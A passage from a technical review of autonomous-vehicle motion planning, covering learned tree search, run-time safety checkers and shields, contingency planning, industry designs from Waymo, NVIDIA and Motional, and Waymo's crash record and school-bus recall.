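| 100 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 200 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |

With the network, 100 iterations were enough to avoid all collisions, compared with 500 without it. But at 30 iterations, the network made performance worse. Peridis and colleagues attribute this to training the network on decisions from 1,000-iteration searches, which left it poorly suited to very short ones. Without any search, the network caused 22 collisions. Combining search and learning therefore worked better than using either alone, but only above a minimum number of iterations.

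To save time, Peridis and colleagues run the network once, before the search starts, on all states in the first few levels of the tree. This takes 26 ms for one level, 30 ms for two, 44 ms for three and 182 ms for four, because the number of states rises from 1 to 16, 241 and 3,616. They settled on three levels. The 44 ms pay off only if the 400 iterations saved would have taken longer than that, or more than 0.11 ms each. (The timings come from a mixture of Python and C++, and Peridis and colleagues expect a pure C++ version to be much faster.)

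In a car with a fast simulator, 400 iterations can take much less than 44 ms. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, timed a tree search at Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, with networks in different roles. Their search chooses one of five values of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from −2 to 2 m/s³. It does so every 0.5 s over a horizon of 8 s. A full tree would have 5^16 sequences, as many as in the example that took 42 hours. The search runs 400 iterations and returns 100 candidate trajectories. On one processor thread of a laptop, it took:

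| Role of the learned networks | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Policy selects branches, simulates the rest of each drive and completes the candidates | 911.8 ms |
| Value network replaces the simulated drives | 256.0 ms |
| Value network evaluates new states, no other role | 48.7 ms |
| Policy selects branches, no other role | 45.7 ms |
| None | 10.1 ms |

The last row uses the Intelligent Driver Model, the simple car-following rule from nuPlan, to simulate and complete the drives. Simulating the full 8 s takes 2.2 ms with the learned policy, even though its network is small, and 0.03 ms with the rule. A search that simulates hundreds of drives multiplies this difference.

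Two of the versions with a network would have met the 100 ms limit, so computation time was only part of the reason for leaving the networks out. The learned policy also made the car overcautious, with fewer collisions but less progress. Its input covered only the car itself and the vehicle directly ahead, so it could not predict when a vehicle would cut in from the next lane. In training, it had learned to leave plenty of room everywhere instead. The search had predictions for the surrounding traffic and needed to slow the car only when a cut-in was likely.

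### Tree search on the roads of Las Vegas

TreeIRL uses learning before and after its tree search. First, a network predicts the most likely movement of each road user for the next 8 s. The search then looks for good ways to drive among these predicted movements. A second network scores the resulting 100 candidates by how closely they resemble human driving, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. This second network learned from 1,360 hours of expert driving by *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that infers people's goals from their choices.

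Because the scorer makes the final choice, the search only has to find a suitable type of behaviour, such as slowing down, and supply enough variations of it, rather than find the single best plan. The number of network calls does not depend on the number of iterations.

With five actions to choose from at each step, the first three levels of the tree contain 155 nodes and the fourth another 625, so a tree of 400 nodes grown evenly would cover less than 2 s. The search goes deeper on promising branches, but the car-following rule still fills in much of the 8 s horizon. With a fixed number of iterations, computing time grows at most roughly linearly with the horizon, because each simulated drive gets longer. However, each additional second reduces the share of all possible action sequences that the search examines by a factor of 25.

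Tomov and colleagues compared TreeIRL with three related planners. The first was TreeIRL's tree search without the scorer. The second, DriveIRL, is an older Motional planner that uses the same kind of scorer but chooses from trajectories that end at preset distances. The third, DriveIRL-Safe, is DriveIRL with a filter that removes candidates likely to collide. In about 7,000 simulated scenes, each of the four planners collided about 1% of the time. In 134 difficult scenes in which another vehicle cut in at close range, the tree search alone collided 31% of the time, DriveIRL 34%, DriveIRL-Safe 16% and TreeIRL 19%.

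The differences were larger on public roads, where the planners drove Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars with a safety driver on board. The takeover counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Planner | Miles driven | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover | Miles per report of driving too slowly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 45 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 87.9 | 13 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
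| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 15 | 7.7 | none reported |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 15 | 17.9 | 134.2 |

DriveIRL-Safe filters dangerous trajectories out of a fixed list. Most trajectories on the list brake or accelerate too much for the situation, so there may be no comfortable one left after filtering. When that happened, the car drove too slowly or braked hard. TreeIRL generates candidates for each situation, so its scorer has better ones to choose from.

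The comparison with the tree search alone is less certain. Each planner had 15 takeovers, so the true ratio between their takeover rates could be from about 1.1 to 5, at 95% confidence. The safety drivers also took over whenever they felt unsafe, and when Tomov and colleagues later simulated these situations, a substantial number would not have led to a collision without the takeover. A smoother planner may therefore have fewer takeovers partly because it feels safer. In Motional's detailed simulator, TreeIRL had a front collision in 3% of runs, compared with 4% for the tree search alone.

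According to Tomov and colleagues, this was the first time a planner based on Monte Carlo tree search had driven on public roads. TreeIRL had one takeover every 18 miles, which would mean several a day for a taxi, so this was a test of driver assistance rather than driverless operation. Traffic lights caused four of the takeovers, while vehicles ahead or cutting in caused none.

### What speed control leaves out

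TreeIRL plans only the car's speed. The car follows the centre of its lane, and other software handles small sideways corrections. The planner therefore can't change lanes, move over for a cyclist, go around a double-parked van or swerve in an emergency.

Adding steering, with three sideways options for each value of jerk, would give 15 actions and 15^16, or 6.6 × 10^18, sequences, 43 million times as many as before. A search of 400 iterations could try each pair of first and second actions less than twice on average. The simple car-following rule would no longer be enough to complete the plans, because it doesn't steer.

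The search also saves computing time by assuming that other drivers won't react to the car. That assumption is reasonable when following a vehicle but not when merging into dense traffic.

Even for speed, the five actions leave out some plans. In the searched part of a plan, deceleration can increase by only 1 m/s² per time step, so a car at constant speed needs 3.5 s to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 m/s². From 50 km/h, it would take about 34 m to stop, compared with 14 m if it braked fully from the start. The rule that completes the plan can apply harder braking, but only from the end of the search tree.

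### Searching only the first action

DriveRL, Xiaomi's driving policy, can drive without any search. *DriveZero* adds an optional search while driving that reuses the policy and the value function from training:

1. Keep the policy's preferred action and sample alternatives from the same policy.
2. Simulate each of these candidates for five steps, or 1 s at the policy's training rate, with the policy choosing every action after the first.
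3. Add up the rewards, and add the value function's estimate of everything that follows.
4. Switch to the best alternative only if its score exceeds that of the preferred action by a set margin.

The margin keeps small errors in the simulation or the value function from making the planner switch. Only the first action varies, so 64 candidates require 320 simulated steps, five for each candidate, whereas a tree with 64 branches at each of five levels would have more than a billion sequences. More candidates mainly add parallel work for the graphics processor, while a longer lookahead adds sequential steps.

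The search improved DriveRL's average over the six usual nuPlan tests slightly:

| Candidates | Average score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 93.01 | |
| 8 | 93.12 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 93.13 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 93.40 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 93.57 | 0.56 |

With 64 candidates, the average gain was 1.0 point in the three tests with replayed traffic and 0.1 in the three with reactive traffic. On the hard reactive scenes, the score did not improve with any number of candidates. This may be because the lookahead extrapolates the current motion of other vehicles and ignores how they would respond to the car.

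The gains are small partly because the policy already scores so high. Search can improve a weak policy more. In LeTS-Drive, the version that learned from rewards had a poor policy network, but with search it drove about as well as the other version.

### Which guarantees survive

A guided search still simulates every branch it follows, so it can reject any plan that collides in its model, even if the networks guiding it are wrong. A planner that does this is sound for the part of the plan it has simulated. But LeTS-Drive, TreeIRL and DriveRL's search all count a collision as a penalty in a total score. In TreeIRL, the penalty depends on the square of the difference in speed, so a gentle contact is penalized only slightly, and the scorer then chooses among the candidates by how human they look. To be sound, these planners need a final check that rejects every candidate that collides in the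 model.

A value estimate does not guarantee safety after the simulated part of a plan. DriveRL's search simulates about 1 s, but an emergency stop from 130 km/h takes 5.2 s. If the value function does not account for a stationary queue, the search can choose a plan that ends in an inevitable collision state. The planner could rule this out by requiring the simulated part to end in an invariably safe state.

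Completeness depends on whether the networks change the order of the search or remove branches from it. A* with a clipped heuristic keeps every unexplored state on its list, so on a finite graph it eventually finds a plan if there is one. The tree searches in LeTS-Drive and TreeIRL also return to neglected actions if they run long enough, but a car has to act after 0.1 or 0.3 s, when they have explored only a tiny part of the tree. The actions they miss tend to be unusual ones, because a policy trained mostly on ordinary driving will give a low probability to manoeuvres such as swerving onto the hard shoulder, which in rare cases is the only safe plan.

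A search is no longer guaranteed to find an optimal solution once its heuristic can overestimate the remaining cost, but clipping the heuristic keeps the solution's cost within a factor of ε of the optimum. The theorem for LeTS-Drive guarantees near-optimality only with unlimited planning time.

Learning does not guarantee a fast search. A misleading heuristic can make A* expand more states than it would with no heuristic. The measured savings in search effort apply to situations that resemble the training data. In unfamiliar situations, where the network's guidance is worst, the search may need more time, so a planner with a fixed deadline may return a poorer plan.

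## How can a learned plan be checked before the car follows it?

A separate program can predict where a proposed trajectory leads and reject it if it is unsafe, before the car follows it. Checking one trajectory takes far less computation than finding the best one. If the checker is sound and the car always has a verified fallback manoeuvre, the safety guarantee does not depend on how the planner works, so the planner can be a neural network that is impossible to verify. However, the car drives more cautiously, and the checker's reliability is limited by the accuracy of its predictions and sensors.

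### Checking is cheaper than finding

Suppose a plan covers 8 s in steps of 0.5 s. To check it against one predicted future, a program goes through the 16 steps, placing the car and all other road users at their predicted positions and testing whether the car overlaps with any of them. With ten other road users, this takes 160 tests. Finding the best plan, however, may mean comparing all 150 billion plans in the earlier five-action example. Doubling the horizon doubles the number of tests but squares the number of possible plans.

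*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports times for planning and collision testing in a system that improves a learned planner's trajectories. Planning took 100 ms on average, while the fastest version of the collision test took 0.64 ms.

Checking a plan can take little computation even if other drivers have choices, because the checker can compute a reachable set for each driver separately. A planner that is still choosing its car's motion can't do this, because each choice may cause a different reaction from the other drivers.

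### A guarantee that does not depend on the planner

The safety proof for Pek and Althoff's fail-safe system holds for any planner, because the car follows a plan only after the plan and a fallback have passed the check together. Their test car therefore stayed safe even when the planner chose random speeds.

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) tested a simpler combination of network and checker on public roads. The network learned to imitate human drivers from 300 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A rule-based program tests whether the car could physically follow the network's trajectory, and whether the trajectory would break traffic rules or come too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If the trajectory fails, the program generates alternatives that follow the lane at various speeds or stop, tests them the same way, and picks the one closest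 to the network's trajectory.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | Network with checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

With the checks, collisions were rare even for networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving, so safety depended mainly on the checker. The ride also became smoother. In more than 150 miles of road tests in central San Francisco, with safety drivers on board, the fallback controlled the car about 7.9% of the time.

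SafetyNet still had one collision every 217 simulated miles, so its checks did not guarantee safety. In one failure, the network steered close to the centre line, which the checks allowed because no rule limited how close the car could get. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance. SafetyNet looks for a fallback only after a plan has failed the checks, whereas the proof by Pek and Althoff requires the car to have one before it adopts the plan.

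### Computing the permitted actions in advance

With a shield, such as the permissive strategies that UPPAAL computed for the CommonUppRoad scenes, most of the checking happens before the drive. On the road, the car looks up which actions are permitted in its current state. The planner either chooses among those actions or chooses freely, and in the second case the shield replaces any forbidden action.

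*Uppaal Coshy* computes shields for systems with continuous variables as follows:

1. Divide the range of each variable, such as position or speed, into intervals, so that the possible states form a grid of cells.
2. Pick regularly spaced sample states in each cell, and mark the cell as safe if none of them breaks the safety rule.
3. For each cell and action, simulate from every sample until the next decision, and record which cells the system can reach.
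4. Remove the mark from any cell in which every action can lead to an unmarked cell. Repeat this step until nothing changes.
5. In each cell that is still marked, permit the actions that lead only to marked cells.

Every action this kind of shield permits leads to a cell that also has a permitted action, so its protection does not end at any horizon. The shield would be provably safe if step 3 recorded every possible transition. Simulation can miss some, so users have to test the finished shield statistically.

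The main example in *Uppaal Coshy* is a ball that a player must keep bouncing by hitting it. A strategy trained only to save effort never hit the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 simulated runs. A strategy trained under a shield hit the ball about 35 times per two-minute run, and the ball never came to rest in 10,000 runs. The shielded strategy's probability of failure is therefore below 0.053% per run, with 99% confidence.

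The ball has only two continuous variables, height and speed, but the shield needed 1.43 million cells and took 218 s to compute. With a coarser grid, the tool may find no safe actions, because a single bad sample rules out an action for the whole cell. Describing the ball by its energy instead of its height reduced the grid to 1,300 cells and the time to 5 s. Merging neighbouring cells that permit the same actions makes a shield easier to store, and it reduced the 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions.

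*Towards Responsible AI* describes a shield that prevents a car from colliding with one other car at a junction without traffic lights. The state consists of each car's distance from the junction, from 0 to 100 m in steps of 2 m, and its speed, from 0 to 20 m/s in steps of 1 m/s. This gives about 1.1 million states. Every 0.5 s, each car can accelerate, coast or brake.

If the shield receives the other car's position late, it has to allow for everything that car could have done since. It also has to track its own car's actions during the delay. With three actions to choose from, each step of delay triples the number of possible action sequences.

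| Delay | Time to compute the shield |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.5 s |
| 0.5 s | 13 s |
| 1.0 s | 48 s |
| 1.5 s | 167 s |

The shields prevented every collision in the simulated tests. With longer delays, they intervened earlier and for longer, because they were always based on the worst case for the other car's behavior. The thesis also measured how this caution affected a robot's score in a simple game, in which the robot collects treasure while avoiding a child. The average score fell from 50 to 30 as the delay rose from zero to three steps.

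Computing a shield, like exhaustive search, becomes slow as the number of states grows. A third car at the junction would multiply the number of states by 1,071. Even if each state took no longer to process, computing the shield would take 27 minutes without a delay and about 50 hours with a delay of 1.5 s. Using a separate shield for each of the other vehicles would avoid this growth, but one shield might permit only braking while another permitted only accelerating.

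*Uppaal Coshy* lets the user leave out variables that do not affect safety, but leaving out one that does can make the shield unsafe. Shields are therefore most practical for situations with few road users.

### Accepting or replacing each plan

A run-time verifier checks only the situation that the car is in, so it needs no table of all possible situations. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, built one for driving decisions made by a language model. Their system works as follows:

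1. A program describes the traffic scene in text.
2. The language model returns three pairs of actions, ranked from best to worst. Each pair combines a speed action (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right).
3. The program translates the best pair into a logical formula. "Decelerate and stay in lane", for example, means that the car slows by more than 0.2 m/s² at every time step and never leaves its lane.
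4. It computes all states that the car could reach while satisfying the formula, and removes those that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users.
5. If some states remain at every time step up to the horizon, the program accepts the pair, and a trajectory planner can look for a trajectory within these states. Otherwise, the program tries the next pair.
6. If all three pairs fail, the car carries out its fallback.

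In one test, the car was approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s and the user had asked it to drive faster. The language model's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. The reachable set became empty at the 24th of 25 time steps, 2.4 s ahead, because the vehicle in front blocked all of it. With a horizon of 2.3 s, the program would have accepted the plan. Keeping speed and moving right also failed, but slowing down in the current lane passed the check.

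When Lin and colleagues added German traffic rules to the check, this last option failed too. The car was already going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which the rules forbid without good reason, so it had to carry out its fallback.

If the reachable set is empty, no safe trajectory of the requested kind exists under the predictions. A non-empty set does not guarantee that one exists, because the program uses a simplified vehicle model and makes the set slightly too large. The trajectory planner must still find an actual trajectory within the set, and the car depends on its fallback until it does.

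Checking took 33 ms on average, while a complete decision took 5.56 s with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.67 s with a smaller model on a local computer. Checking all 12 pairs of actions was also faster than running either language model. With so few options, the language model doesn't save time, but it provides a preference among the safe actions.

The predictions matter more than the computing time. Lin and colleagues compared several versions with DiLu, a language-model driver that has no formal check, in 30 simulated drives of 6 s each on a busy four-lane motorway. "One future" means the check assumes other vehicles keep their speed, and "all futures" means it uses those vehicles' reachable sets.

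| Version | Drives without a collision | Time steps under fallback | Distance per successful drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiLu | 53% | none | 95 m |
| One future | 73% | 6.8% | 94 m |
| One future, with traffic rules | 97% | 25.0% | 68 m |
| All futures | 100% | 7.4% | 89 m |
| All futures, with traffic rules | 100% | 26.9% | 70 m |

Checking against one future still allowed collisions, because a vehicle ahead could brake unexpectedly when the car no longer had a safe action. Checking against all futures prevented these collisions and shortened the distance by only about 5%. The traffic rules had a larger effect, but these figures exaggerate it because many drives began with the car too close to the vehicle in front, so it first had to brake hard to restore the required distance.

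While a verifier like this one accepts or rejects whole decisions, a *predictive safety filter* changes the planner's action as little as possible. At each time step, it looks for a sequence of actions u(0), u(1), … that minimises

|u(0) − u_planner|²,

where u_planner is the action the planner wants. The sequence must avoid collisions and end in a set S of safe states. Zheng and colleagues state the condition on such a set: in every state in S, some action must keep the car in S. Pek and Althoff's invariably safe set is one example. The car carries out u(0), and the filter then repeats the calculation. If it finds no solution, the car continues with the previous sequence, which is known to end in S.

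Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, a stationary queue is 20 m ahead and the plan is to hold this speed for another 0.5 s. The car would then have 13.1 m left but would need 13.8 m to stop, even at full braking of 7 m/s². The filter instead makes the car brake at 0.7 m/s² during this half second, which is just enough for it to still be able to stop in time. After that, the car has to brake fully. A filter that changes the plan as little as possible can therefore delay hard braking without preventing it.

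### Choosing among several planners

An arbiter receives plans from several planners and picks one, so a rejected plan does not have to trigger the fallback. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, combined PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that led nuPlan in 2023, with a version of the learned planner FlowDrive that includes some rule-based processing. In each planning cycle, their system does the following:

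1. Both planners propose a trajectory.
2. A shared verifier assumes that other road users keep their present velocity, and rejects any trajectory that would cause a collision within 2 s.
3. The arbiter scores the remaining trajectories for safety, progress and comfort, and the car follows the best one. If the scores are equal, it follows the learned planner.
4. If the verifier has rejected both trajectories, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

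Le Large and colleagues tested several configurations on the 1,118 Val14 scenes with reactive traffic. Each planner already had its own check, but it worked only below 5 m/s and braked the car at about 4 m/s².

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed with its own check | 25 | 92.18 |
| FlowDrive with its own check | 25 | 92.96 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 92.82 |
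| PDM-Closed with the shared verifier | 17 | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive with the shared verifier | 15 | 93.37 |
| Both planners with the shared verifier | 16 | 94.18 |

The stricter check accounts for the whole reduction in collisions from 25 to 16, since either planner alone had about as few collisions when used with the shared verifier. Having two planners improved the score, most of all on interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenes, where the combination scored 54.1 and the individual planners scored 42.7 and 44.1. In ten scenes with crashed cars in the way, both planners scored zero on their own, but the combination scored 29.8. Switching between planners can also lower the score. In four of the 14 scene types in Val14, the combination scored up to 2.4 points less than the better planner.

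Le Large and colleagues examined each of the 16 remaining collisions:

| Cause | Collisions |
| --- | --- |
| Scene starts during or just before an unavoidable collision | 5 |
| False or unstable detections in the recorded data | 5 |
| Wrong prediction or inaccurate perception | 4 |
| Other road user at fault, but nuPlan blames the car | 2 |

According to the paper, no planner could have avoided the first ten collisions. If those ten also occurred with the original planners, the stricter check reduced the other collisions from 15 to six. Only four of those six were real failures. A better choice between the two plans would not have prevented them, because the constant-velocity prediction and noisy perception data affected both planners.

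A second planner also adds less protection than its low failure rate suggests. PDM-Closed's plans failed the check in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive's in 0.37%. If these failures were independent, both planners would have failed in about three of the 166,806 time steps. Both failed in 197, so the same situations tend to be difficult for both. Adding FlowDrive to PDM-Closed reduced emergency braking only from 0.14% to 0.12% of time steps.

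The 2 s look-ahead is adequate for city traffic, which makes up most of nuPlan, but not for fast motorways. Even with no latency, a car that notices a stationary obstacle 2 s ahead and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling at 115 km/h or less. Mosaic also does not require the emergency stop itself to pass the check, so it lacks the guarantee that a verified fallback would provide.

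### When every candidate fails

A checker rejects all the candidate plans more often when it tests them against more possible motions of other road users. When Hu and colleagues tested candidates against only the most likely motion of each road user, every candidate failed in 11.2% of planning cycles. When they included every motion with a probability of at least 10%, this rose to 22.6%. They kept the weaker test, which can accept a plan that leads to a collision if another driver makes the second most likely motion. If every candidate fails, their car follows the centre line of its route at its current speed, without checking that this is safe.

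Hu and colleagues say their test is not a formal safety certificate, but it did help. On 220 simulated routes, their system reduced collisions from 117 to 97 even though the car drove further, so collisions per kilometre fell from 8.2 to 5.6. In a smaller experiment on 36 routes, the system had 10 collisions with the test and 17 without it.

Frequent fallbacks can be hazardous because a following driver may not expect the car to brake hard. SafetyNet reduced uncomfortable braking because, unlike DriveIRL-Safe, it is not limited to a fixed list of trajectories. Another remedy is to slow down before a fallback becomes necessary.

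Hu and colleagues do this with a radar that measures the distance d to the nearest obstacle the car is approaching. The car may not exceed the speed v at which

0.4 s · v + v²/(2 · 4 m/s²) = d − 2 m,

so it can always stop 2 m short of a stationary obstacle with a reaction time of 0.4 s and moderate braking. At a distance of 30 m, the limit is 48 km/h. Together with a rule that makes the car brake in proportion to how far it exceeds the limit, this reduced the strongest jolts by a quarter and collisions per kilometre by 36%.

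### Keeping several futures open

A single trajectory that must be safe in every likely future has to avoid every place another road user might be, so many candidates fail. Contingency planning, the proactive approach, relaxes this requirement by planning a separate continuation for each outcome, so only the shared first part of the plan has to be safe in every likely future.

In the form that Zheng and colleagues describe, the planner builds a tree with one branch b for each possible course of events. If it weights the branches by their probabilities p(b), it minimises

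Σ p(b) · J(b),

where J(b) is the cost of the plan along branch b. Every branch must be safe, and all branches must use the same actions until the time at which the car will be able to tell which future is happening. Without this last condition, the planner could prepare for a cut-in only in the branch where the cut-in happens, as if it knew the future.

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h, and a vehicle 40 m ahead in the next lane is doing 80 km/h and may move over in 2 s. A planner that assumes the vehicle will stay in its lane keeps the car at 120 km/h. If the vehicle moves over, the car is then 18 m behind it and must brake at 7.9 m/s² to stay at least 10 m away. If the car slows gently at 1.5 m/s² during the first 2 s, it needs to brake at only about 3 m/s² after the vehicle moves over. If the vehicle stays in its lane, the car has lost 11 km/h and can speed up again.

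A contingency planner has to decide when to stop planning for more than one possible future. Zheng and colleagues give the example of treating a cut-in as certain once its estimated probability exceeds 95%, and planning for both outcomes until then. The resulting plan is only as good as this estimate. The number of possible futures can also grow exponentially with the number of nearby drivers. If each of ten drivers may do one of two things, there are 1,024 combinations, so the planner has to select the few that matter most.

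Contingency planning and safety filters can make up for each other's weaknesses. The contingency plan reduces the need for the filter to intervene suddenly, while the filter checks each action as the car drives. The planner can also require every branch of the plan to end in the filter's set of safe states, which extends the safety check beyond the planning horizon.

### When planner and checker share an error

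A checker cannot correct a perception or prediction error that it shares with the planner. In Hu and colleagues' system, the learned planner also supplies the predictions used in the collision test, so one wrong prediction can both produce a dangerous plan and let it pass the test. The system's radar-based speed limit helps because it does not depend on these predictions, but it covers only obstacles in front of the car.

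Roadside sensors can provide a second view. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a roadside unit that combines its own observations with data from nearby automated cars. The unit predicts everyone's movements for the next 3 s and checks for collisions, red-light violations and stuck cars. It sends a replacement plan to each car in danger, and the other cars keep their own plans.

Two automated cars with separate checkers may both brake for each other at a junction without traffic lights, leaving them safe but deadlocked. The unit can avoid this by comparing combinations of candidate plans for all the affected cars and deciding which one goes first. It limits the number of candidates per car because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of cars.

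Wang and colleagues tested the method in simulation with seven driving systems on 46 routes, each with two to eight automated cars. Safety violations fell by 88% on average. The unit always keeps braking as an option for every car, even when braking would not prevent a collision. It uses the same combined picture of the scene to detect dangers and to choose replacement plans, so a road user missing from that picture is left out of both steps.

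## Which combinations drive on public roads?

Waymo's driverless taxis use a learned planner, and a separate program checks each trajectory before the car follows it. NVIDIA describes a similar division in the system it supplies to carmakers. At Motional, one learned component proposes trajectories and another chooses among them. None of these descriptions includes a proven safety guarantee. The main public evidence for Waymo's safety is its very good crash record, although several recalls involved cars that detected a hazard and then made the wrong decision.

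### Waymo's planner and its backstop

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model in which two components feed a decoder. The faster component combines camera, lidar and radar data. The slower one, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, looks for unusual situations, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. The decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. This model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it, and also uses reinforcement learning in simulation.

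The vision-language model only gives the planner hints. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space. Neither post mentions a search over action sequences.

The separate program, which Waymo calls a validation layer, checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. It is supposed to act as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. But Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques. Pek and Althoff's safety proof requires a checker that never accepts a dangerous plan, so it would apply here only if someone proved that the layer meets this requirement.

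Waymo also does not explain in either post how independent the layer is of the planner. According to Waymo, the same decoder generates the trajectories and produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies heavily on those signals, it could share the planner's errors.

Waymo also does not explain in the posts what the car does after a rejection. The car might brake, follow a second trajectory or pull over, and it might or might not have verified that manoeuvre beforehand. The posts give no planning horizon or latency.

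### What NVIDIA and Motional have described

NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes combining the company's Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed the parts when presenting the company's work with Mercedes-Benz: Alpamayo, a policy and safety evaluator, classical driving software and a safety operating system. The classical software could serve as a second planner or as the fallback, but the list doesn't specify which.

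NVIDIA's published planning horizon and latency for Alpamayo are for research models, and a Mercedes on sale may run a smaller or faster model.

Motional's design is closest to the generate-and-score planners in the research literature. Hu (2025), in *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning*, explains that a prediction network generates a small set of varied trajectories and a conventional optimiser adds more. A learned ranker then picks one based on safety, comfort and resemblance to human driving.

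This design scores trajectories partly on safety, so in principle it can choose a comfortable trajectory over a slightly safer one. Hu does not mention a separate checker or give figures for horizon or latency. Motional's road test of TreeIRL was an experiment, so TreeIRL's 8 s horizon may not apply to this design.

| Company | What proposes the trajectory | What checks it | What happens if the check fails | Horizon and latency |
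| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Learned model | Separate AI-based layer | Not explained in its two posts | Not given in its two posts |
| NVIDIA | Alpamayo, with classical software in an unspecified role | Independent safety checks | Not specified in these descriptions | 6.4 s and 99 ms, from two research models |
| Motional | Learned model and optimiser | Learned ranker, no separate checker named | Not applicable | No figures in Hu's account |

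Tesla presented a tree search with a neural network in 2021 as work in progress, so the presentation doesn't establish what Tesla's cars run in 2026. Researchers at Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but its distance formulas don't specify which planner a Mobileye product uses or what the car does when a plan violates them.

### The record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares how many crashes they had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from the published reductions.

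| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The human figures come from police reports and estimates of local traffic. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ a lot between neighbourhoods. It also counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

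Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the injury crash figure for human drivers on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is less precise because it is based on only three events. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, so the count may omit crashes for which it hasn't obtained one.

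This category combines serious injuries with deaths, and the fleet has driven too few miles for us to conclude much about deaths alone. Even if none of the three crashes had been fatal, we could only conclude from the 3/n rule that the rate of fatal crashes is below 1.1 per 100 million miles. That is about the US average for deaths, which also includes rural roads and freeways.

The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison can't be used to judge how well Waymo's cars drive on them. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat, but Waymo notes that nobody has good data on how many miles such drivers drive.

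The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion from older data. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes.

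The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it covers only injury crashes and includes later years.

IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage.

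### Why the planner can't take the credit

Crash rates depend on everything that affects a trip, including sensors, maps, prediction, planning, checking, remote assistance, the company's decisions about where and when to drive, and how other people behave around the car.

Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. These totals don't show whether the planner caused the difference. The planner may have waited when a person would have gone, the sensors may have spotted crossing traffic sooner, or the difference may come from the absence of drunk driving.

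The smallest published reduction in injury crashes, 48%, was for front-to-rear crashes between vehicles. Waymo's cars had 88 of these, nearly half of all their injury crashes. The published categories don't separate out crashes in which another driver ran into a Waymo car that had braked because a plan was rejected.

To isolate the planner's effect, a company would have to run different planners in the same cars on similar routes, as Tomov and colleagues did at Motional. Waymo's totals instead combine years of software releases. They can also hide a fault that one release introduced, especially if it causes traffic violations rather than crashes.

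### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Waymo released software with such a fault in August 2025. US drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for the bus, then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account to the US road safety agency, explains why. The planner had a second objective, to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, when a car was yielding to a bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move it out of the way.

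The car was already yielding to the bus, so perception was not the main problem. A wrong prediction triggered the behaviour, but the planning error was to prioritise clearing the way over staying stopped. Waymo's fix reversed that priority.

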